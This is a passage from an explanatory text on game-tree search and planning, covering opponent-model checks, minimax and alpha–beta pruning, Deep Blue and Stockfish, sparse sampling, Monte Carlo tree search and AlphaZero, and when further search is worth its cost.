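Rock-paper-scissors has a more useful middle option. Suppose the modeled opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Value of p | Agent's policy | Average score if the model is right | Average score against the worst opponent |
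|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each object 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3 of the time, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle policy keeps two-thirds of the possible gain and takes a third of the risk. The agent has to choose p separately, based on how much evidence supports the model and how large a loss it can tolerate.

Another approach is to trust the model until the opponent stops behaving as it predicts. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with a capped depth of reasoning, like those described earlier. An opponent that reasons more deeply can mislead such an agent, because the agent can model only opponents that reason less deeply than it does.

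The main test is a 12-round game about dividing money. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. The receiver assumes the sender either makes random offers or is a selfish player with one of two simple policies. Rejecting a selfish sender's low offers benefits the receiver, because that sender then offers more. Rejecting a random sender's offers has no effect on later ones, so the receiver accepts them all.

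A deeper sender can exploit this. It starts with a high offer, which a selfish sender is very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then offers very little. The receiver still believes the sender is random, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence.

Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks to detect this:

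1. It compresses the list of offers with gzip, an ordinary file compression program, and does the same with 200 simulated lists for each type of sender. A list that repeats the same low offer compresses unusually well.
2. It compares its total earnings with what it would expect to earn from each type.

If no type passes both checks, the receiver gives up its model and rejects every further offer. A deeper sender can foresee this, so it has to make more varied and more generous offers to avoid being caught. With one choice of settings, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

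The drawback is false alarms. A receiver facing a sender whose offers really are random should earn 0.5 per round on average, but even the most lenient settings reduced this to about 0.4. With the strictest settings, the receiver almost always eventually rejected a harmless sender.

In a strictly competitive game, the agent can fall back on minimax instead. Alon and colleagues tested this in a game where player 1 knows which of two payoff tables applies and player 2 has to infer it from player 1's moves. Player 1 can bluff by playing as if the other table applied. A simple opponent then loses 4 points per round, but one that reasons more deeply recognizes the bluff and wins 2 points per round. Without a check on whether the opponent's moves fit its model, player 1 mistakes the deeper opponent's moves for random noise and keeps bluffing. With the check, player 1 notices the mismatch and switches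 to minimax, after which both players score zero.

### Learning from surprising moves

A minimax search treats Black's last move only as a change to the board, but a player with limited time can also use it as evidence. An apparent blunder by a stronger player is a warning, as in the earlier example of the queen given away for nothing. If a supposedly weak opponent makes an excellent move, White should lower its estimate of e.

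Suppose Black sacrifices a queen and White's search finds that the sacrifice loses. Suppose also that White's search is wrong about 5% of such sacrifices, and that Black would play a sound one 80% of the time and an unsound one 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sacrifice is sound is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81.

White should look again before taking the queen.

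The chance that the sacrifice is sound depends on what else Black could have played. If all of Black's other moves were clearly losing, Black might try even an unsound sacrifice 30% of the time, and the chance that it is sound drops to about 12%.

Minimax with unlimited computing power would not need this update about the position, because it would already have followed every line after the sacrifice to the end of the game. No real chess player has searched every line, so White can still learn about the position from Black's decision to sacrifice. Even with a complete search, White would have to learn from Black's moves how likely Black is to fall into a trap.

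This kind of learning is hard to turn into a general algorithm. To judge how surprising a move is, White has to know how good the alternatives were. But White's estimates of the positions those alternatives lead to should take into account what Black's choices would reveal, so each estimate depends on many others. White could settle all of them by searching the whole tree, but then White wouldn't need to learn about the position from Black's moves.

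White could start from positions where the opponent's choices hardly affect the estimate. If White sees a checkmate in one move, Black has almost certainly blundered, however strong Black is. White can be much less sure about a position where it seems to be a pawn ahead after a long exchange of pieces, especially if a stronger player chose to enter that position.

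## Searching part of the game tree: minimax in chess

Most chess positions are too far from the end of the game for a program to follow every line that far, so it has to stop early and estimate which side is better. Shannon described how to do this in 1950, and the strongest chess programs of 2026 still use a version of his method.

### Minimax to a fixed depth

A ply is one move by one player. To search a position to a depth of d plies, a program takes these steps:

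1. It uses the rules model to list the legal moves, and makes each of them in memory.
2. It does the same in every new position, for White and Black in turn, until each line is d plies long or the game has ended.
3. It applies an evaluation function, an estimate of how good a position is for White, to the last position in each line. If the game has ended there, it uses the actual result.
4. It passes the scores back towards the starting position, keeping the highest score at each of White's turns and the lowest at each of Black's.
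5. It plays the move with the best score for its own side.

If f(s) is the evaluation of position s, and V(s, d) is its score after a search of d plies, then

V(s, 0) = f(s)

V(s, d) = max over a of V( T(s, a), d − 1 ) if White is to move

V(s, d) = min over b of V( T(s, b), d − 1 ) if Black is to move.

Shannon's example of f adds up simple differences between the two sides. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. The king counts for 200, more than everything else together, so that the program always chooses checkmate over winning material. Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, White has one more isolated pawn than Black, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 28. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2,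 so White is slightly better.

Shannon described the coefficients for pawn weaknesses and mobility as rough estimates, and thought that particular positions could contradict almost any chess principle. Because f is approximate, a search of d plies gives a weaker guarantee than a complete minimax search. White can be sure only of reaching a position that f scores at V(s, d) or higher, and if that score is wrong, the position may be lost for White.

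Such a program examines some continuations and leaves out the rest. One could call this sampling the future, but the program doesn't draw continuations at random, as the methods in the next section do. It also doesn't emulate Black.

### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon used the name "type A" for a strategy that searches every line to the same depth, and he expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions. At a microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic in 1950, the program would take more than 16 minutes on each of its moves, or over ten hours in a 40-move game. It would look only three moves ahead, and would stop there even if a king was in check.

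People search very differently. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud while they chose a move. In one of these experiments, which Shannon reports, the master considered 16 lines, from one to nine plies long, containing 44 positions in all.

Shannon's type B strategy imitates this with two additional functions. The first, g, determines where a line may stop. It is 1 if a piece is under attack by a less valuable one or has more attackers than defenders, or if a check is available, and 0 otherwise. The program continues each line until g is 0, but always for at least two moves and never for more than about ten. The second function, h, rates how much each move is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks get high ratings, defensive moves medium ones, and most other moves low ones. The required rating rises with depth, so the program considers all its own first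 moves but only the most forceful ones later in the line.

With 30 moves in each position, a search of six plies leads to 729 million final positions. If h lets through only five moves on average, six plies lead to 15,625 final positions and twelve plies to 244 million, so the program can search twice as deep while reaching only about a third as many final positions.

The function h may discard the best move. Shannon warned that moving a piece to where the opponent can capture it looks bad but is often very strong, because the capture would leave the opponent worse off. Searching deeper doesn't recover a move that h has rejected.

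Type B was the more popular strategy until the 1970s, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page. By then, faster computers and more efficient methods of searching every move had allowed type A programs to overtake type B programs.

Shannon also noticed that both types of program always make the same move in the same position, so anyone who has beaten one can win again by repeating the same moves. He suggested choosing at random between moves with nearly equal scores, and picking openings at random from a stored collection.

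### Skipping lines that can't matter

Alpha–beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the result, is the most important of the methods that made type A practical. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function would score the nine resulting positions like this:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
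| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The program works through the table from left to right, starting at the top. It has to score all three replies to A, and finds that A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 6, so B might still be better. The second scores 2, and the program can now skip the third. The first reply to C scores 1, so the program can skip the other two. It plays A after scoring six positions instead of nine.

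The skipped scores don't affect White's choice. Let x be the missing score for B. The value of B is the lowest of 6, 2 and x, so B is worth 2 if x is 1,000 and −1,000 if x is −1,000. Whatever x is, B is worth at most 2, and White already has a move worth 3. The program can therefore reject B without calculating its exact value.

In a deeper tree, the same reasoning applies to Black. Suppose Black has a reply that limits White's score to 2, and the program is now examining a different reply. If the first answer it finds for White scores 6, that reply is worth at least 6 to White, so Black would not choose it, and the program can skip White's other answers. To make these comparisons, the program carries two numbers through the tree. Alpha is the score White can already get, and beta is the score Black can already limit White to. The program stops searching a position as soon as alpha is at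 least as high as beta.

The number of positions the program scores depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it had tried Black's second reply to B before the first, it would have scored only five positions. If it had tried C, then B, then A, it would have scored all nine.

In the best case, the program always tries the best move first. The number of final positions for b legal moves and d plies is then

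b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* credits this formula to Levin in 1961. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, established it as a lower limit for any program that computes the minimax value of such a tree. The table shows the numbers for 35 legal moves.

| Depth in plies | Plain minimax | Alpha–beta, best case |
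|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 3,001,249 |

The formula has two main terms because the program has to prove two things. To prove that White can get at least a score v, it needs one good move at each of White's turns and every reply at each of Black's, as in a weak solution. Over six plies, that takes 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 lines. To prove that Black can hold White to v, it needs every move for White and one good reply for Black, which takes another 42,875 lines. The line in which both sides play their good moves belongs to both proofs, so the program has to examine it only once.

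A program can't order moves perfectly before searching them, so it has to estimate which are best. One quick way is to try captures first, starting with those in which a minor piece or pawn takes a major one. Another method, iterative deepening, is to search one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that came out best in the previous search. This repeats some work, but the earlier searches are small compared with the last.

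Alpha–beta search uses its guesses to decide which lines to examine first, and skips a line only when it has proved that the line can't affect the result. A wrong guess about the order therefore only slows the search, while a mistake by Shannon's h can lose the game.

### Losses just beyond the horizon

Alpha–beta search doesn't correct the mistakes that come from stopping early. A program's horizon is the number of plies it searches, and moves just beyond it can reverse the score.

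Shannon's example is an exchange of queens. White takes Black's queen with its own, and Black is about to recapture. If the search stops between the two captures, White seems to be 9 points ahead. Shannon concluded that applying an evaluation function of this type in the middle of an exchange is meaningless.

The usual remedy is a quiescence search, which develops the idea behind g. When the program reaches its depth limit, it keeps examining moves that could change the score quickly, mainly captures. The player to move may also stop and accept the current score, since nobody is forced to capture. In Shannon's example, Black recaptures because that returns the score to 0, while stopping would leave it at +9 for White. If White's only remaining capture would give up a rook for a pawn and bring the score to −4, White stops at 0, and the program passes this score back.

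These searches usually end quickly because every capture removes a piece. Checks can go on for much longer, so programs that include them need a limit.

A quiescence search doesn't prevent every such mistake. Suppose White searches four plies deep, and Black can trap a white bishop with a quiet move and capture it on the following turn. White can't save the bishop, but can first offer a pawn with a threat that forces Black to take the pawn.

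| Ply | White plays normally | White offers the pawn first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White makes some move | White offers a pawn |
| 2 | Black traps the bishop | Black takes the pawn |
| 3 | White makes some move | White makes some move |
| 4 | Black captures the bishop | Black traps the bishop |
| Score at the horizon | −3 | −1 |

In the second line, the search stops on White's turn. White has no good capture, so the quiescence search ends there with a score of −1. The program gives up the pawn, and two plies later it loses the bishop too, which leaves it 4 points behind instead of 3. This is called the horizon effect. A program may repeat the mistake several times, giving away material each turn to push the loss beyond its search depth.

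The program would avoid this mistake if the pawn offer and the forced reply didn't count towards the four plies. It would then search six plies along that line, find the score of −4 and keep its pawn. Programmers call this an extension. However, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that adding two plies for every such pair of moves almost always makes the search grow so large that in practice it never finishes.

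Campbell and colleagues built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Kasparov in 1997. They gave each side credit for forced moves and extended the search only when enough credit had built up. They called a move forced if it scored much better than every alternative, and gave the most credit where a player had only one legal move. With a threshold of 2 plies, a credit of 2.5 extended the search by one ply and a credit of 3.25 by two. When one side used its credit, the other side had to give up the same amount. A single check therefore changed the search little, but a long series of checks and forced replies was searched much more deeply.

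### When searching deeper makes the choice worse

In chess and checkers, programs that search deeper have almost always played better, as Zuckerman and colleagues note. Most researchers assumed this was true of every game until Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that it isn't.

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of trees in which searching deeper makes the program's choice of move increasingly random, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game. As the search gets deeper, all the moves are more likely to get the same score, so the program has to choose among them at random. If half of the moves are correct in each position where the choice matters, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches 1/2. The proof assumes that the evaluation function's errors in different positions are independent.

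Minimax can also magnify errors. Suppose White has a won position that stays won after any of Black's 30 replies, and the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss 1% of the time, independently in each position. Minimax gives the right answer only if all 30 evaluations are right, which has a probability of 0.99^30, or about 0.74. The error rate rises from 1% to 26% because taking the minimum selects any position that the function wrongly scores as lost.

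In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found the same effect in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. Each square of the board starts with a random 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other cuts what is left horizontally and does the same. They take turns until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1 and loses otherwise. Nau set the probability of a 1 at about 0.38, which gives both players a reasonable chance of winning.

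An obvious evaluation function for this game is the number of 1s left on the board. Nau calculated how often a program using it would choose correctly when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. He then changed how the numbers get onto the board, and called this second version an incremental game. Each move in the tree randomly adds 1 to the strength of the position or subtracts 1 from it, and the last square contains a 1 if the total is positive. The table gives the probability of a correct choice 14 moves before the end.

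| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The figures for Pearl's game are exact apart from rounding, while those for the incremental game come from 3,200 simulated games. In both games, a 13-ply search always leads to the right move.

Deeper searches do worse in Pearl's game even though its evaluation function becomes more accurate near the end. Comparing the numbers of 1s identifies the right move 95% of the time three moves from the end, compared with 60% at fourteen moves. This is strong evidence against the suggestion, made by some readers of Nau's earlier work, that real games escape the problem because their evaluation functions improve in the same way. Chess evaluation functions of that period were also notoriously inaccurate in endgames.

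Nau thought the difference between his two games was a more likely explanation. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board are independent, so one may be won and the other lost. In the incremental game, positions that follow from the same earlier position tend to have similar strengths. Chess is more like the incremental game, because a player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves. In the example with 30 replies, White might be a queen ahead after all of them, and an evaluation function would then be unlikely to rate any of the resulting positions as lost.

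This is the most common explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006). *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) offers another. It uses a model in which positions have a range of values, not just won or lost, and finds that modelling the evaluation errors realistically is enough to remove the effect. The two explanations are compatible, and both attribute the effect more to the artificial trees than to minimax itself. But Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, returning to the subject thirty years later in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), still listed the relative influence of the various factors as an open question. Chess programmers therefore have good evidence that searching deeper helps, but no general theorem guaranteeing it.

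### Deep Blue

Deep Blue combined Shannon's two strategies. Campbell and colleagues wanted it to search every line to some minimum depth, as insurance against simple mistakes, and to follow forcing lines much further. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper than it did. The team estimated that following forcing lines reduced Deep Blue's minimum depth by about two plies, and accepted this tradeoff.

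The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. One processor searched the top of the tree and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few plies deeper. The chips searched the last four or five plies and ran the quiescence search. In the match against Kasparov, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. In three minutes it typically searched every line about 12 plies deep. Campbell and colleagues later tested a smaller version on two positions from the match and estimated that its longest lines reached about 40 plies.

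Deep Blue relied heavily on pruning. With 35 moves per position, 12 plies lead to about 3.4 × 10^18 positions, and plain minimax would have needed some 850 years to examine them at Deep Blue's speed. In the best case, alpha–beta search examines about 3.7 billion positions, which would have taken half a minute. Deep Blue examined some 23 billion in three minutes, including those on its extended lines.

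*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) estimates that Kasparov examined two positions per second, or 360 in three minutes. Deep Blue beat him by only 3.5 points to 2.5, so Kasparov must have chosen his positions extremely well, evaluated them much better than Deep Blue did, or both.

The year before, Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2. Campbell and colleagues decided afterwards that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. They raised the number of features the chip could recognize from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly in response to mistakes in those games. The score was essentially a sum of values for these features, like Shannon's formula but far longer. For instance, a rook on an open file got a value that depended on whether enemy pieces guarded the squares at the far end.

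A programmer who adds a feature to an ordinary chess program has to weigh the better score against the time it takes to compute, because a slower program searches less deeply and may play worse. Deep Blue's chips took the same time to score a position whatever values its designers gave the features, so this problem largely disappeared. But nobody could add a new feature once the chips were made, and the thousands of values were hard to tune.

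### Stockfish in 2026

Stockfish is a free program that runs on ordinary computers. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search over 500 million positions per second. That is about four times Deep Blue's average, though the comparison is rough because programs may count positions differently. With perfect move ordering, each additional ply multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35, so searching four times as many positions wouldn't add even one ply. Yet Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers. Most of its advantage over Deep Blue must therefore come from better evaluation and a better choice of lines.

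Since August 2020, Stockfish has been able to evaluate positions with a neural network, a large formula whose coefficients are learned from examples instead of chosen by a programmer. Its developers call the network "efficiently updatable" because a move changes only a few squares, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of starting again. The search that uses these evaluations is still a form of alpha–beta.

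The examples come from another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, which also plays the handicap games described earlier. The developers trained the network for version 18 on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and the network for version 19 on hundreds of billions. They still decide which facts about a position the network receives. Version 18 added information about which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added information about pairs of pawns.

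In a match against version 18, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a 44-point lead means scoring about 56 points in 100 games. The developers changed several things at once, so the Elo gain doesn't measure the contribution of the network alone.

Most modern programs are closer to type A but skip or shorten lines that look unpromising. One method is to imagine that the player whose turn it is passes, which the rules of chess forbid. If a shallow search shows that the position is still so good for that player that the opponent would have avoided it, the program abandons the line, because a real move would normally be better than passing. This fails in zugzwang, where every legal move does harm. Deep Blue's designers used such searches to detect threats, but didn't think there was enough evidence to justify pruning with them.

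A second method searches moves that come late in the program's ordering to a reduced depth. If one of them scores unexpectedly well, the program searches it again to the full depth. Unlike alpha–beta pruning, both methods can discard the best move. Shannon's h carried the same risk, but it could drop a move just for looking bad, whereas these methods drop a move only after it fails a short search.

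Stockfish also corrects its evaluations while it searches. If positions with a certain pattern repeatedly turn out worse in the search than the network predicted, the program lowers its evaluation of similar positions. The developers report that this and other changes have made version 18 much better at evaluating fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold a draw by staying behind its defences. Fortresses are hard for any program with a limited search depth. If White is a bishop ahead but cannot make progress, it will still be a bishop ahead 20 or 40 plies later, so a deeper search returns the same misleading score.

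The developers still have to weigh accuracy against speed. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that in August 2026 they accepted a new network that was slightly slower than the old one, so the engine examined fewer positions in the same time. In games with very long time limits, the network's better evaluation more than made up for this.

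## Sampling futures at random and deciding when to stop

Alpha–beta search can skip only the replies it proves irrelevant, which doesn't help when outcomes depend partly on chance and a single action can lead to millions of different states. A planner can instead run its simulator a limited number of times and treat the results as a sample.

### A cost that ignores the number of states

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that a small sample can be enough. A Markov decision process is a one-player problem in which each action earns a reward and leads to a random next state. Chess takes this form if White assumes that Black follows a fixed policy. The planner can give its simulator any state and action, and gets back the reward and one random next state, but never the full list of possible next states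 or their probabilities.

Later rewards count for less. The planner multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. To choose among k actions, it does the following:

1. It runs the simulator C times for each action, which gives kC next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and continues until the tree is H steps deep.
3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of 0 and works back to the start using the formula below.
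4. It takes the action with the highest value.

The value of a state s with h steps left is

V(s, h) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′, h − 1) ],

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a and the average runs over the C sampled next states s′. With two actions and three samples of each, every state has six successors, so a tree four steps deep ends in 6^4 = 1,296 states.

The theorem holds for any margin of error ε. If the planner chooses C and H correctly and replans at every step, its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The running time is at most proportional to (kC)^H, and neither C nor H depends on the number of states, which may be infinite.

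If values lie between 0 and 1, the average of 100 random samples typically misses the true average by 0.05 or less, whether there are a thousand possible next states or 10^40. Opinion polls rely on the same fact. The planner learns very little from 100 samples about which states are possible, but it only needs their average value.

Errors from different levels of the tree add up, but discounting by γ shrinks them. If sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, and the error at one level is at most α, then the error at the level above is at most γ(λ + α). With γ = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and an error of at most 2 at the bottom, the bounds at successive levels up the tree are 1.005, 0.508, 0.259 and so on, approaching 0.01.

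For rewards of at most Rmax, Kearns and colleagues set

λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4 and Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ)

H = log_γ(λ/Vmax), rounded up

C = (Vmax²/λ²) × (2H ln(kHVmax²/λ²) + ln(Rmax/λ)).

These numbers are enormous even for an easy problem. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the tree is 8 steps deep and C is about 5.4 million, so (kC)^H is about 2 × 10^56. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing how the amount of computation grows. In practice, a planner would start with much smaller values of C and H and increase them while time allows.

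The planner can also save work by taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. This can reduce the running time to its square root. The planner can merge identical states at the same depth, or replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with an evaluation function.

### One reward hidden in a tree

Every planner that has only a simulator faces the exponential growth in some problems. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree of depth H in which each state has two actions leading to different states. Only one state at the bottom, chosen at random, carries a reward. The earlier states give no information about where it is, so the planner has to make a number of simulator calls proportional to 2^H.

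The depth H depends on how heavily the planner weights future rewards. If ε is 0.1 and the largest reward is 1, H is about 22 for γ = 0.9, and the tree has about 4 million final states. For γ = 0.99, H is about 229 and the tree has nearly 10^69 final states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that sparse sampling is practical only when the planner doesn't need to look far ahead.

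Sampling also doesn't reduce the branching that comes from the agent's own choices. If every action has only one possible result, all C samples of an action are identical, and the method becomes ordinary look-ahead search. In chess, White would still have to compare all its own moves even if it sampled Black's replies.

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids the exponential growth in problems where different actions often lead to similar states. The planner draws one shared set of next states for each step and uses it to evaluate every action. If it draws a state with probability 0.2, that state gets a weight of 2 for an action that would lead there with probability 0.4, and a weight of 0.5 for an action that would lead there with probability 0.1.

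With 5 actions, 100 samples and 10 steps, the tree method ends in 500^10, or about 10^27, states. The shared sets require about 5 million comparisons (10 × 5 × 100 × 100). Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the number of samples can grow polynomially with the horizon if the actions' possible results overlap enough and some other conditions hold. In three simulated control problems, their planner matched or beat tree-based ones.

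This doesn't contradict the lower bound. In the tree with the hidden reward, two actions never lead to the same state, so the planner can't use samples of one to evaluate the other. Chess has some overlap because different move orders can reach the same position, but each move has only one immediate result.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much time on hopeless actions as on good ones. If a planner could rule out half of the actions at every step, a search ten steps deep would take 1/1,024 of the work. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a method called UCT that gradually moves its samples towards the more promising actions. UCT is the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

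1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the tree it has built so far, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. **Expand.** It adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** It plays a rollout from there, a simulated game in which a simple policy, often a random one, chooses the moves for both sides.
4. **Back up.** It adds the result to the average of every move on the path and increases their sample counts by one.

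Whenever time runs out, the program can play the move with the best average result so far. Kocsis and Szepesvári assumed that an unfinished alpha–beta search, by contrast, would have to pick a move at random.

The selection rule comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. A player who always pulls the lever with the best average so far may never discover that another is better. The rule therefore gives each move a score of

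mean + √(2 ln N / n),

where mean is the average result of the move's samples, n is their number, and N is the number of samples of all the moves in that position. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. For slot machines with fixed odds, the chance that a machine's true average is higher than its score is at most 1/N^4.

Suppose White has two moves. The first has a mean of 0.6 after 10 samples, and the second has a mean of 0.5 after 3 samples, so N is 13. The table shows what happens if every new sample of the second move is a loss.

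| N | Score of first move | Mean of second move | Score of second move | Next sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.316 | 0.500 | 1.808 | Second move |
| 14 | 1.327 | 0.375 | 1.524 | Second move |
| 15 | 1.336 | 0.300 | 1.341 | Second move |
| 16 | 1.345 | 0.250 | 1.211 | First move |

The second move has the lower mean from the start, but the program returns to the first only after three losses in a row. It never abandons the second move completely, because that move's bonus grows slowly while the program samples the first.

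On Black's turns, the program applies the same rule with the results reversed. This gradually turns the averages into something like minimax values. Suppose Black has two replies to a move, one that wins for White and one that loses for White. If the program samples both equally, White's move has a mean of 0.5. Once 90% of the samples have gone to the reply that loses for White, the mean is 0.1.

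Inside a tree, the odds change as the program learns which replies are best, so the slot-machine proof doesn't apply directly. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that a larger bonus makes up for this. For problems with a fixed horizon, they proved that the probability of choosing the wrong move approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" tested UCT on random game trees in which each move adds or subtracts a number and the sign of the total decides the winner. One set of trees had 2 moves per position and 20 plies, the other 8 moves and 8 plies. UCT needed about as many samples as alpha–beta search to find the right move reliably, and sometimes fewer if a small error rate was acceptable. Uniform random sampling stopped improving while still making many mistakes. The trees resemble Nau's incremental game, in which neighbouring positions have similar strengths,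 so they don't test how UCT handles a single reply that reverses the result.

Random sampling had already worked well in backgammon, poker and Scrabble, and the first master-level programs for Go on a 9 by 9 board used Monte Carlo tree search. However, Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) report in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* that games with very many moves often require changes to the basic method.

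### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, replaced rollouts with a neural network. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the full version. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a learned policy, and an estimate of the game's expected result. When the program adds a position to its tree, it backs up this estimate instead of playing the game to the end.

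The move probabilities affect selection. In the simplified formula that Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, give, the bonus for a move is proportional to

p / (n + 1),

where p is the network's probability for the move and n is how often the program has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.5 and nine visits gets 0.05, while an untried move with a probability of 0.02 gets only 0.02. The earlier rule has to try every move at least once. AlphaZero can put off moves that the network considers unlikely, so its tree grows much more selectively.

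The program learned both outputs by playing against itself. After each game, training moved the network's estimates towards the actual results, and its move probabilities towards how often the search had tried each move. The search chooses better than the network alone, so copying the search improves the network, which improves the next search. Training for chess took about nine hours with 5,000 specialized processors producing games in parallel, and would have taken about five years with only one.

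AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Its score of 57% is equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish 60 million. The figures of 80,000 and 70 million in ChessBase's *The future is here* come from an earlier match in 2017.

The programs used different hardware, and AlphaZero's neural network takes much longer than Stockfish to evaluate a position, so the numbers of positions don't measure total computation. Matches with unequal thinking time are a more practical comparison. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish outscored it only when given 30 times as much time.

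Silver and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the belief that alpha–beta search is inherently better for chess. But AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in both evaluation and search, and the version of Stockfish it played did not yet have a neural network, so much of AlphaZero's advantage may have come from its evaluation.

Even AlphaZero searches far more than people do. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told VentureBeat that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision. AlphaZero examines more positions than that in two thousandths of a second.

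### Traps that sampling can miss

A random sample can easily leave out the one reply that matters. Suppose a move by White allows 30 replies, one of which lets Black force checkmate. If White wins 90% of random rollouts after each of the other 29, the move averages 0.87 and looks much better than a sound move that averages 0.6. More rollouts don't help if Black's replies stay random, because the average is accurate for a random opponent.

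Chess Programming Wiki's *UCT* page presents UCT as the remedy for this flaw. Once one of Black's replies has done well in the rollouts, UCT samples it more often and White's average falls. But this can take a long time. If Black must find two exact moves, each among 30, a random rollout has only a 1 in 900 chance of containing both. The first may be a queen sacrifice that loses in nearly every other rollout, in which case UCT would seldom sample it again.

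In 2010, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman described what they called search traps, which a player falls into by making a move that gives the opponent a forced win within a few plies. They found that shallow traps are common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. In chess, UCT often failed to identify these traps and spent much of its time examining far deeper lines.

Minimax finds these traps easily. If Black makes a move, White answers and Black gives checkmate, there are at most about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines to check, which takes a modern program a fraction of a second. This helps explain why UCT succeeded in Go well before it was competitive in chess. A learned policy reduces the danger by giving many forcing moves a high probability from the start, but the search may still reach the crucial reply too late if the policy gives it a very low probability.

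### When more thinking is worth its cost

Every search method eventually has to stop, and in 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated when to stop as a decision the agent must make. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the loss from the delay. A computation that can't change the choice has no benefit, even if the agent learns a lot about the position from it.

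Suppose White estimates that move A wins 60% of the time and move B wins 55%. Another minute of search would settle B's true win rate, which White thinks is 76% with probability 0.3 and 46% with probability 0.7. The weighted average of these is 55%, which matches the current estimate.

If B turns out to be worth 0.76, White switches and gains 0.16. Otherwise, White still plays A and gains nothing. The expected improvement is 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048. If using the minute now lowers White's chance of winning later in the game by 0.02, the expected net gain is 0.028 and White should continue searching. If White is short of time and using the minute lowers that chance by 0.06, it should play A at once.

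The benefit of searching depends on how close the moves are in value. If A were worth 0.75, the same search would improve White's expected result by only 0.003. If A were worth 0.8, the search would be useless, because B could never overtake it.

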